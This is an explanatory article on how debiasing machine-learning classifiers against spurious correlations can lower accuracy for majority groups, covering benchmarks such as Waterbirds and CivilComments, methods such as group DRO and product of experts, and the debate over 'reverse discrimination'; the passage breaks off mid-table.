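# The accuracy that debiased classifiers cost majority groups, and the risk of reverse discrimination

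## Groups, shortcuts and what debiasing changes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "waterbird" or "landbird", or online comments into "toxic" or "acceptable". Engineers usually train one by adjusting it to make its average error over thousands of labelled examples as small as they can. This standard training, which research papers call empirical risk minimisation, favours any pattern that lowers the average error, including shortcuts, which are patterns that have nothing to do with what the label describes. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training or the decision rule meant to stop a classifier relying on a shortcut, or to even out its errors between groups. It usually raises accuracy on the cases where the shortcut fails, but it can lower accuracy on the cases where the shortcut works, which are normally more numerous.

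*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists many names for the problem, including shortcuts, dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias. Another name, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that seemed to understand human speech. Hans was following his questioners' facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see a face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

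### A bird and its background

The standard demonstration uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a classifier can do well on the data by using the background and learning little about the birds. Their classifier reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. The benchmark is still hard. A classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) correctly classifies 97.3% of landbirds on land but 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

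A bias attribute is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally by two conditions. First, the attribute must nearly determine the label in the training data, written H(*y*|*a*) ≈ 0, which means that almost no uncertainty about the label *y* remains once the attribute *a* is known. Second, there must be an unintended rule that predicts the label from the attribute alone. An example is bias-aligned if that rule classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if the rule gets it wrong. Bias-aligned examples, such as a duck on a lake, are also called majority examples, and bias-conflicting ones, such as a duck in a bamboo forest, are called minority examples.

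Whether a strong correlation produces a shortcut also depends on how easy the correlated feature is to learn. Nam and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour almost always went with the digit, then tested on images where the two were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for one trained on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour was almost as accurate as it would have been without the correlation. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so the digit network relied on colour, but the colour network did not rely on shape.

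Whether a shortcut looks harmful depends on the test data. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured a standard classifier on each of the four Waterbirds groups. They had tuned it for accuracy on its worst group, which probably explains why it does better on that group than the classifier in the earlier experiment.

| Group | Share of training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
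| Landbirds on land (majority) | 73% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 22% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 4% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 1% | 72.6% |

The average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share, is 97.3%. This is the in-distribution accuracy, measured on test data drawn in the same way as the training data. If half of each kind of bird stood on each background, with the same classifier and mix of species, the average would drop to about 86%. If the original pattern were reversed, so that 95% of the birds stood on the "wrong" background, it would drop to about 74%. These two figures are out-of-distribution accuracies, because the link between the bias attribute and the label has changed. No mixture of the four groups can push the average below the worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, which is why researchers report that number so often.

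### A majority of examples and a majority of people

A "majority" group here is one with more examples, and those examples need not come from a socially dominant group, or from people at all. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that researchers use to test hair-colour classifiers, the bias attribute is gender, because blond hair is correlated with being female. Blond women are therefore majority examples and dark-haired women are minority examples.

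The two senses differ more clearly in toxicity data. The dataset CivilComments-WILDS, part of the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), consists of online comments that crowdworkers marked for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Of the 133,782 comments in its test set, 7,969 (6%) mention white people, and 12% mention the most common identity, female. The eight counts add up to 71,854, and some comments mention several identities, so at least 46% of the test set mentions none, by far the largest group. The shortcut in these data is to label a comment toxic because it mentions an identity, so the well-served majority consists largely of harmless comments that mention no identity. A harmless comment about white people is a minority example, like a harmless comment about Black people.

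The accuracies partly support this. Among models that the WILDS researchers trained to balance toxic against non-toxic comments, accuracy on non-toxic comments was 73.4% where they mentioned white people, 72.2% where they mentioned Black people and 92.6% where they mentioned Christians. The gap between the first two groups was larger for Liu and colleagues' standard model, which scored 84.7% on the non-toxic comments about white people and 74.6% on those about Black people. In both cases the groups record what a comment mentions, without assuming any knowledge of who wrote it, so an extra error on a comment that names no identity could affect an author of any background.

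Sometimes the socially disadvantaged group is the numerical majority. The same WILDS paper examines records of New York police stops, where the task is to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Black and Hispanic pedestrians account for more than 90% of the stops, and the models perform worst for them. Training models on the worst-served groups did not shrink the gap. It more likely comes from noisier data for those groups, possibly a product of biased policing, and removing a shortcut would not fix that.

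### How the methods work

The simplest methods keep the training procedure and change how much each example counts. Reweighting multiplies the loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) on examples from small groups, typically by the inverse of the group's share of the data. Resampling has much the same effect by drawing from every group equally often. Both normally require someone to label the groups first. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids most of this labeling. It trains a standard model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples repeated (100 times each for Waterbirds). It still needs a small validation set with group labels for tuning.

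Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the training objective. Let *L_g*(θ) be the average loss of a model with parameters θ on group *g*, and *p_g* the group's share of the data. Standard training minimises the sum of *p_g* · *L_g*(θ), so a group with a 1% share has almost no effect on the total. Group DRO minimises max_*g* *L_g*(θ), the loss of the group with the highest loss, which doesn't include the groups' shares. In practice, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight towards the groups with high loss during training.

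Other methods use a deliberately biased model as a guide. Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side and push one towards easy examples, mostly those the shortcut solves. They weight each example in the other network's training by the biased network's loss divided by the sum of the two losses, so the weight is close to 1 where the biased network fails and close to 0 where it succeeds. A variant called product of experts combines the two models' predictions during training, so that the main model learns little from examples the biased one already answers correctly.

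Adversarial removal trains a second network to predict the bias attribute, such as gender, from the main network's internal representation of the input. Training penalises the main network whenever the prediction succeeds, with the aim of making the attribute impossible to recover from the representation.

Training with equal-error constraints requires the loss, the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives wrongly flagged) or the false negative rate (the share of actual positives missed) to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Liu and colleagues point out that worst-group methods, by contrast, are designed to lower the highest group loss and do not require equality.

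Changing a classifier's decision threshold does not change the trained model. A toxicity classifier gives each comment a score and flags those that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The operator can use the same threshold for everyone or a different one for each group.

### An invented example

Suppose a classifier makes one decision about each of 10,000 people, 9,500 of them majority examples and 500 minority examples. In this made-up example, debiasing changes the results as follows.

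| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (9,500) | 97% | 93% | 285 | 665 |
| Minority (500) | 60% | 85% | 200 | 75 |
| All 10,000 | 95.15% | 92.6% | 485 | 740 |
| Unweighted mean of the two groups | 78.5% | 89% | | |

The minority gains 25 percentage points of accuracy and the majority loses four, yet total errors rise by 255 because each point represents 95 people in the majority and only five in the minority. The 125 errors saved in the minority would offset a majority loss of about 1.3 points, and any larger loss increases the total. Debiasing therefore makes the classifier worse by average accuracy but much better by the mean of the two groups' accuracies.

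Whether debiasing reduces total errors also depends on the population where the classifier is used next. In a population with 5,000 people from each group, the original version makes 2,150 errors and the debiased version makes 1,100. Debiasing reduces total errors if the minority makes up more than roughly 14% of the population, and increases them if its share is smaller.

Debiasing raises a majority member's risk of being misclassified from 3% to 7% and lowers a minority member's risk from 40% to 15%. The minority member is still about twice as likely to be misclassified.

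### Four outcomes, and reversal

That example is a redistribution, in which one group's error falls and another's rises. Three other outcomes are possible, and more invented figures, again starting from 97% and 60%, show how they differ.

| Outcome | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 97% | 60% | 37 points |
| Every group gains | 98% | 75% | 23 points |
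| Redistribution | 93% | 85% | 8 points |
| Levelling down | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Every group loses | 88% | 55% | 33 points |

The gap narrows in all four cases, so a report that debiasing "reduced the disparity" could describe any of them, including the two in which nobody benefits. Levelling down is the case in which the better-off group gets worse and the worse-off group gains nothing. A constraint that requires only equal errors can lead to levelling down, because harming the better-off group satisfies it as well as helping the worse-off group does. Harming the better-off group doesn't improve the Group DRO objective, but it doesn't worsen it either, as long as that group's loss stays below the maximum across groups.

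Published results often give only average and worst-group accuracy, which can mislead about how the other groups fared. In one Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO moved the average from 97.3% to 97.4% and the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9%, but the remaining groups, taken together, stood still or slipped slightly. Even the smallest group makes up 1.2% of the average, so the worst group's 16.9-point rise would by itself add at least 0.2 points, and the average rose by only 0.1. With stronger regularisation (limits on how closely the model may fit its training data) and more tuning, the same method raised the worst group from 63.7% to 91.4% while other groups lost accuracy, and the average fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. When they reweighted the rare groups in MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, the average fell from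 82.8% to 81.2% and the worst group from 66.4% to 64.8%. One group may still have gained, since Sagawa and colleagues suspect that training overemphasised the rare group and harmed the others.

A reversal occurs when the group that used to be better served ends up with the higher error rate. A redistribution that ended at 84% accuracy for the majority and 88% for the minority would be a reversal, while one that ends at 93% and 85% is not. A reversal can occur even when every group improves, if the minority improves enough to overtake the majority. Sagawa and colleagues came across the mechanism when they added a term to group DRO that put more emphasis on small groups during training, with a constant *C* setting its strength. The accuracies of the four bird groups were balanced at *C* = 2, but at *C* = 4 the small groups gained accuracy and the large ones lost it.

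### Where the worry got its name

In the ethics statement of *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) warn that debiasing could lead to "reverse discrimination against samples in such a majority group". They acknowledge that their debiasing method for language tasks improves performance on out-of-distribution data but lowers in-distribution performance, which they equate with performance in the majority group. That group could therefore suffer more errors, they say, in medical imaging, face recognition and the detection of toxic comments.

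Liu and colleagues had named the same three applications two years earlier, as places where standard training fails certain groups through shortcuts. Jeon and colleagues tested their method on sentence pairs, factual claims, duplicate questions and two sets of ordinary photographs, but not on any of the three applications, so their statement about those is a forecast. They also refer to discrimination against samples, but a sample such as a landbird on land cannot be discriminated against, and "reverse discrimination" has legal meanings that depend on how an institution treats people. Accuracy tables do not show which people, if any, the majority examples represent, and the charge depends on that too.

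## Why raising accuracy for one group can lower it for another

Debiasing can lower a majority group's accuracy for several reasons, and developers can avoid only some of these losses. The classifier may stop using information that helped with majority examples, which no better algorithm can replace. It may also have too little training data to learn from the remaining information, or the debiasing method may damage the classifier, but developers can remedy both problems. In some datasets, the loss appears only because the test labels are wrong.

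### Giving up a useful cue

Suppose a classifier must choose between two equally common labels and has two cues. A core cue, such as the shape of a bird, points to the right label 80% of the time. A bias cue, such as the background, points to the right label 95% of the time. The cues err independently within each label, so there are four possible cases: both cues are right, only the core cue is right, only the bias cue is right, or neither is right.

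| Core cue | Bias cue | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% |
| Wrong | Right | 19% |
| Right | Wrong | 4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1% |

The cues disagree on 23 of every 100 examples, and the bias cue is right on 19 of those. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the bias cue and ignores the core cue. It is right on every majority example and no minority examples, which makes it 95% accurate overall. A rule that follows only the core cue is right on 80% of each group. Switching to that rule lowers majority accuracy by 20 points and raises minority accuracy by 80, but overall accuracy drops by 15 points because there are 19 majority examples for every minority one.

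A classifier can also follow the bias cue in only some of the disagreements. If it followed the cue in a random quarter of them, it would score 85% on the majority and 60% on the minority. All these rules lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of classifiers for which no group's accuracy can rise without another's falling. Here, each percentage point of accuracy gained on the majority lowers accuracy on the minority by four points.

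If the background matches the label in a share *q* of new examples, the rule that follows the background has accuracy *q*, while the core rule stays at 80%. The core rule is therefore more accurate only when *q* is below 80%. After a moderate shift from 95% to 85%, the background rule still leads by five points, but if *q* falls to 50%, the core rule leads by 30.

With better core information, the majority loses less accuracy when a classifier stops using the background. Suppose there are three independent core cues, each right 80% of the time. The rule with the highest average accuracy overrides the background only when all three cues contradict it. It scores 99.2% on the majority, 51.2% on the minority and 96.8% on average. A majority vote of the three core cues scores 89.6% on both groups, so dropping the background now lowers majority accuracy by about 10 points. The break-even rate is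 still 80%.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares one shared classifier with a specialist for each group, when both the core feature and the background are measured with noise. In the majority group, where the background matches the label, the best specialist adds the two measurements. In the minority group, where the background contradicts the label, the best specialist subtracts the background measurement. No single weighting can do both, and the loss from sharing one classifier grows with the strength of the spurious correlation. If the core measurement alone would give 80% accuracy and the background alone would give 95% on the majority, the majority specialist scores about 97% on its own group and 14% on the minority. Using both specialists would avoid the loss, but to choose between them, a system would have to know whether the background contradicts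 the label before it knew the label.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a case in which two core inputs together determine the label, though neither alone gives any information about it. If minority examples make up a share λ of the data, a rule that uses only the shortcut has average accuracy 1 − λ and zero accuracy on the minority, as in the two-cue example. Using the core inputs would give perfect accuracy on both groups, yet stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, still favours the shortcut. A classifier can therefore rely on a shortcut that it does not need for accuracy.

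### One model for groups that differ

A similar conflict arises between groups of people when the same measurement predicts different things for each. US lenders face it because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as commonly read, bars them from using different predictive models for different groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) analyses a linear model that two groups, red and blue, must share.

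A model with one feature shows the conflict. Suppose each unit of the feature raises the outcome by 1 in the red group and has no effect in the blue group, and the feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both. A shared model with slope *b* then has a mean squared error of (1 − *b*)² for red and *b*² for blue. If the red group makes up 90% of the population and each group's errors are weighted by its size, the best slope is 0.9, with errors of 0.01 for red and 0.81 for blue. Weighting the groups equally gives a slope of 0.5 and an error of 0.25 for each. The population's average error rises from 0.09 to 0.25 because the red group's error increases.

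Limited data can shift errors between groups while barely changing the total. If a small sample leads the designer to a slope of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the equally weighted error rises only from 0.25 to 0.26, but red's error falls to 0.16 and blue's rises to 0.36. Fallah and colleagues prove that, in general, estimation can shift errors in this way. When the groups differ greatly and the designer does not know how their characteristics are distributed, the best plan moves towards collecting similar amounts of data from each group, even if the designer cares more about one of them.

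Whether one group's accuracy can be traded for another's depends on the algorithm's inputs. *Algorithm Design* (2021) calls inputs group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under the algorithm that is best for it, and group-skewed if one group has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for the other. With balanced inputs, every move along the frontier between fairness and accuracy lowers one group's error and raises the other's. With skewed inputs, the frontier also includes a stretch where both groups' errors rise while the gap between them narrows. A designer would choose a point there only if they valued a smaller gap for its own sake.

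*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) restates an earlier theorem that deleting group identity from the inputs strictly reduces welfare exactly when the remaining inputs are strictly group-balanced. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that under some fairness measures, the best available compromises between fairness and performance include rules with an upper limit on the predicted chance of success, which favour people who are less likely to succeed.

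### Too little data to replace the shortcut

Removing a bias attribute can lower accuracy even when the attribute adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this for linear regression without noise in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. In their set-up, the core features exactly determine both the target and the spurious feature. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and training selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

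Their simplest example has two core features and one training example. The true target is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + *a*·*z*₂, where *a* is a fixed number. The training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. A model without *s* puts a weight of 2 on *z*₁ and 0 on *z*₂, because the example contains no information about *z*₂. A model with *s* can put a weight of 1 on both *z*₁ and *s*. Training selects this model because its squared weights add up to 2 rather than 4.

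Substituting the formula for *s* shows that this second model predicts 2*z*₁ + *a*·*z*₂, so it gives a weight of *a* to *z*₂, a feature that never varied in training. The true weight is 2, so the model with *s* is more accurate whenever *a* is between 0 and 4. For a test case with *z*₁ = *z*₂ = 1, the true answer is 4, and the predictions are as follows.

| Value of *a* | Prediction with *s* | Prediction without *s* | More accurate |
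|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | Without *s* |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | With *s* |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | With *s* |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | Without *s* |

Adding a third core feature shows why groups fare differently. Suppose the true weights are 2, 2 and 2, *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃, and the model is trained on one example in which only *z*₁ is nonzero. With *s*, the model behaves as if its weights were 2, 2 and −2, so it is exactly right for people who differ only in the second feature and badly wrong for people who differ only in the third. Removing *s* gives both of these features a weight of zero, which raises the first group's error and lowers the second's.

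Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 gives the general condition under which removing *s* lowers a group's accuracy. Training sets the weight on *s* from the directions in which the training data vary, but that weight also affects predictions in the directions the data did not cover. The ideal weight for those unseen directions depends on how the test group varies along them. Keeping *s* helps if the learned weight has the same sign as the ideal one and is less than twice as large. Otherwise, removing *s* helps or makes no difference. Because groups vary in different ways, removing *s* can help one group and harm another.

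Balancing the data so that *s* and *y* are unrelated does not determine whether using *s* helps or hurts accuracy, because the weight the model learns for *s* also depends on the core features. In another of their examples, *s* equals 1 in every training and test case, so it carries no information about *y*, yet training still gives it a weight of 1/3. With true weights of 1, 0, 1 and 0, the model with *s* does worse on the test cases than the model without it. If the true weights are instead 1, 0, −1 and −1, the training data stay the same, but the model with *s* can do better on test cases chosen to have the same values of *s* and *y* as before. No statistic computed from *s* and *y* alone can distinguish the two situations.

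Khani and Liang also tested neural networks on CelebA. The task was to predict whether a person wore lipstick, and the bias attribute was wearing earrings. One network received the photograph and a marker for earrings, and another received only the photograph. Each trained on 1,000 labelled images. A third network, described below, used self-training.

| Group | Share | With marker | Without marker | Without marker, self-trained |
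|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings (majority) | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Both (majority) | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Lipstick only (minority) | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Earrings only (minority) | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Average accuracy fell by only one point, but the changes for individual groups were much larger. Accuracy weighted by group size fell from 87.6% to 82.5% for the two majority groups together and rose from 74.7% to 82.4% for the two minority groups. Accuracy for people who wore both lipstick and earrings fell by almost 11 points.

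Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang gave the network both hair colour and earrings, then removed hair colour, accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Their theory predicts this because some of the removed feature's weight shifts to the remaining spurious feature.

The toxic-comment experiment used Wikipedia comments that contained any of 17 identity terms. Replacing the terms with a placeholder lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments containing "gay", which raised accuracy on them by 19 points, but it missed more toxic comments containing the word, which lowered accuracy on those by 40 points.

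Khani and Liang's remedy is self-training. The model that uses the bias attribute first labels a large set of unlabelled examples (50,000 for CelebA). A second model, without access to the attribute, then trains on those labels together with the original ones. In the linear theory, the second model makes the same predictions as the first without depending on the attribute, so a change in the attribute cannot affect its predictions.

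Self-training recovered much of the average accuracy but did less for the majority. On CelebA, the majority groups regained only about a quarter of what they had lost. On pairs of handwritten digits, where the second digit matched the first 90% of the time, self-training restored the full average of 92.7% but undid most of the minority's gain. Accuracy on mismatched pairs rose from 53.4% to 64.1% when the shortcut was removed, then fell to 56.7% after self-training. On toxic comments, self-training raised accuracy only to 89.6%. Khani and Liang attribute the remaining loss partly to biased labels and partly to comments that are toxic about one identity but not about another, where the identity term is informative. Extra labelled data also helped in the digit experiment, where the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew.

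### Equal errors on memorised data

In computer vision, debiasing can leave every group worse off. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) explains this by splitting each group's expected test error into three parts. Noise, *N*, comes from disagreement in the labels. Bias, *B*, is the model's systematic error, in the statistical sense, and is unrelated to bias attributes. Variance, *V*, is the extra error from learning from one limited sample. For groups A and B, the gap in error is |(*N*_A + *B*_A + *V*_A) − (*N*_B + *B*_B + *V*_B)|.

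In small models, noise and bias dominate. Both show up as errors on the training set, so a rule that equalises training errors has a good chance of equalising test errors too. In a large image classifier, the noise term is usually zero because most image datasets have a single label per picture, and the bias term is close to zero because the network can fit every training label. The gap then reduces to the difference in variance, |*V*_A − *V*_B|, and the training set gives no information about it.

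A network that fits its training data perfectly already satisfies an equal-error constraint on that data, because it makes no errors for either group. The gap in accuracy between groups remains on new data, and a method can narrow it by lowering accuracy for both. Predicting by coin toss, for example, would close the gap completely. Zietlow and colleagues suspect that some methods lower accuracy by adding noise to training or by using unsuitable synthetic images.

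One study compared a range of methods on CelebA, averaging over 13 labels and taking men and women as the groups. The methods included oversampling, adversarial training and penalties for unequal errors. Each narrowed the standard fairness gaps but lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one that started out worse off. Most published evaluations had reported only overall accuracy and a fairness gap, which do not show whether accuracy fell for each group. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) found a similar problem on three classification tasks. As the fairness penalty grew stronger, the groups' losses moved away from the Pareto frontier, meaning that another model could have reduced at least one group's loss without increasing any other's.

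If variance causes the gap, more varied training data should help everyone. Zietlow and colleagues generated such data with a method called g-SMOTE. It blends a real photograph with several similar ones that have the same label, using the internal representation of a network that produces synthetic faces, and adds the results to the training set. With 10,000 training images, average accuracy rose from 89.41% to 89.58%, and accuracy on the worse-off gender rose from 85.68% to 85.91%. The gap in true positive rates (the share of actual positives the classifier finds) widened slightly, from 23.2 to 24.7 points, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the change.

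The gains from g-SMOTE are small. In a separate comparison, ordinary augmentation with random image distortions raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%, and g-SMOTE added less than a further 0.2 points. Better generalisation can help both genders, but gains this small give no reason to expect it to offset a large loss for the majority group.

The trade-off also returned when four groups were defined by combining gender with the label, as most work on shortcuts does. With 160,000 training images, generating extra data for whichever group was doing worst raised worst-group accuracy from 61.74% to 68.06% but lowered average accuracy from 87.37% to 85.77%. Generating extra data evenly left both figures almost unchanged. The finding that no group has to lose accuracy therefore holds for groups of people, but not for groups in which the bias attribute contradicts the label.

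### When the test labels carry the bias

So far we have assumed that the test labels are correct. If they carry the same bias as the training labels, a classifier gains in-distribution accuracy by reproducing that bias, and a method that corrects it appears to lose accuracy.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives an example. Among 36 members of a disadvantaged group, 18 are in a promising category and 18 in an unpromising one. Twelve of the promising members and six of the unpromising members deserve a positive label. A classifier that uses only the category does best by accepting the promising members and rejecting the rest, which is correct for 24 of the 36. If two thirds of the positive cases are missing from the records, the promising category has four positives and six negatives left, so standard training produces a classifier that rejects everyone in the group.

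| Rule for the disadvantaged group | Accuracy on the 24 recorded cases | Accuracy on all 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 75% | 50% |
| Accept the promising half | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The better rule looks more than eight points worse on the biased records, although it is almost 17 points better in reality. An equal opportunity constraint, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups, can recover it. With this constraint, a classifier could reject the whole disadvantaged group only if it also rejected the whole advantaged group, which would produce a large error there because that group's records are intact. In this example, the constraint recovers the better rule as long as the disadvantaged group makes up less than three quarters of the population, and it does not reduce accuracy for the advantaged group.

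The theorem makes strong assumptions: the two groups have the same true rate of positives and equally noisy labels, the bias affects members of the disadvantaged group regardless of their other characteristics, and the data are plentiful. The advantaged group must also be large enough, or the labels clean enough, to satisfy two inequalities. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) proves that these inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, and extends the result to noise that varies from person to person.

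The choice of constraint also matters. In Blum and Stangl's model, requiring equal acceptance rates can fail to recover the best classifier even when the labels are otherwise perfect. Requiring both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates recovers it when positive cases are missing, but not when they are mislabeled.

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan used a simulation to show that biased labels can make fairer classifiers appear less accurate. They built data modelled on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records used to study predictions of reoffending, and gave each case both a true label and a biased one. Among the classifiers they tested, the fairer ones were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the true labels. The simulation assumes that the true label is unrelated to group membership. Wick and colleagues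 say that if groups really differ, enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy.

Evidence from real data is scarcer, because few datasets have two sets of labels. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 students that includes both their actual school results and people's guesses of those results. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and the actual results may also be biased. On much larger census datasets, which have only one set of labels, performance fell as the limit on unfairness tightened.

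The type of bias determines whether a fairness constraint is the right correction. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) separates label bias, where the recorded labels are wrong, from selection bias, where some cases are missing. Suppose each person in half of a group has a 90% chance of deserving a positive label, each person in the other half has a 10% chance, and two thirds of the positive cases go missing. A perfectly fair model would give the remaining cases an average score of 34%, compared with 50% for a similar group with complete records. Forcing the two averages to match would move the model away from the fair scores.

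Sometimes the records can rule out a proposed explanation. In one of Favier and colleagues' examples, no man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label and every man with a doctorate has one. Random mislabelling would have left exceptions, so the men's true rate must be the recorded 5/7. The women's true rate can be at most 15/37, so mislabelling alone cannot explain the records if both groups have the same true rate. When an explanation passes such a check, however, the records usually fit many different amounts of bias, and the right correction depends on outside information.

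The argument about biased labels hardly applies to a benchmark like Waterbirds, where the species label is correct whatever the background. If a debiased classifier misidentifies a landbird on land, it has made an error whatever the test set, and a different mix of backgrounds would change only how much such errors count in the average. The argument applies much better to toxic comment detection, where annotators may have marked harmless uses of identity terms or dialect as toxic, and where researchers have tried to correct the labels.

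### When theory predicts no trade-off

The majority group need not lose accuracy if the core cue alone determines the label and training succeeds in using it. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks of this kind. In the simplest, the core feature equals the label and the background takes one of two values, so the data form four points. As long as all four points occur, the boundary with the widest margin between the classes ignores the background, however strongly it correlates with the label.

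Nagarajan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a background feature added that correlated with the label. As this correlation grew stronger in the training data, accuracy fell steadily on test data where it was reversed. They trace such failures to two skews. The geometric skew arises because a classifier can fit the few exceptions, where the background doesn't match the label, with smaller weights than it needs to fit the whole majority, where it does. The classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the background as a shortcut for the majority and the digit itself for the exceptions. The statistical skew arises because gradient descent can take a very long time to reduce its early reliance on a correlated feature. In their easy tasks, linear classifiers do not rely on the shortcut without either skew.

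The accuracy loss in Khani and Liang's regression also disappears once the training examples cover every direction in which the core features vary. The model without the spurious feature then recovers the true weights and predicts the target exactly for every group. This result depends on noiseless labels and on core features that determine the target.

A misplaced decision threshold can also lower accuracy. Moving the threshold or rescaling the scores for each class can recover some of that loss, but neither adds information the classifier lacks. In Waterbirds, the species can be identified from the bird itself, so a loss of majority accuracy should in principle be avoidable. But whether a comment is toxic can depend on the identity it mentions, so a classifier that cannot use the identity term will make some errors however much training data it has.

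## Experiments on language benchmarks

Researchers who debias language classifiers usually train them on a standard dataset, then test them in-distribution, on held-out examples from the same dataset, and out-of-distribution, on a challenge set of examples where a known shortcut often fails. Jeon and colleagues did this for three tasks with BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters. Their results, like most on these benchmarks, are now dated, although experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some larger models still use the same shortcuts.

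### Three datasets and their challenge sets

In MNLI (MultiNLI), the classifier must decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. When a hypothesis contains only words from its premise, the answer is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples that fit this pattern and 261 that break it. They built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that all have this word overlap, but in which only half of the premises entail their hypotheses. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Crowdworkers scored about the same on both halves of a sample, 75% and 77%. BERT scored at least 95% on each type of entailment and at most 16% on each type of non-entailment.

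FEVER pairs a claim with evidence from Wikipedia, and the classifier decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The shortcut is to rely on the claim's wording. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model that saw only the claims reached 61.5% accuracy, against 88.9% for one that also saw the evidence. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) introduced the challenge set, FEVER Symmetric, which balances claims and evidence so that guessing from the claim alone is no better than chance. In an invented example, the claim "The bridge did not open until 1932" would appear once with evidence that the bridge opened in 1932 and once with evidence that it opened in 1920. A classifier that had learned to reject claims containing "did not" would get one of the two wrong.

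QQP consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the classifier decides whether they are duplicates. Duplicates tend to share many words. The challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning, such as "How do I convert pounds to euros?" and "How do I convert euros to pounds?" (again an invented example).

### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe the steps of product-of-experts training:

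1. Train a bias model that relies on the shortcut, for example by giving it only measures of word overlap, and then freeze it.
2. For each training example, multiply the bias model's probability for each label by the main model's, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the loss from this combined prediction, and adjust only the main model.
4. Use the main model alone on new examples.

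The loss is the negative log of the correct label's entry in softmax(log *p_d* + log *p_b*), where *p_d* and *p_b* are the probabilities from the main model and the bias model.

One easy MNLI example has the premise "We have Kroger but not a Skaggs" and the hypothesis "We have a Kroger but no Skaggs". Jeon and colleagues' bias model gives a probability of 91.4% to the correct label, entailment, and 7.2% to contradiction. A hard MNLI example has the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care", which is a contradiction despite the shared words. Suppose the bias model gives this pair the same probabilities, and the main model has learned nothing yet, so it gives every label one third.

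| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
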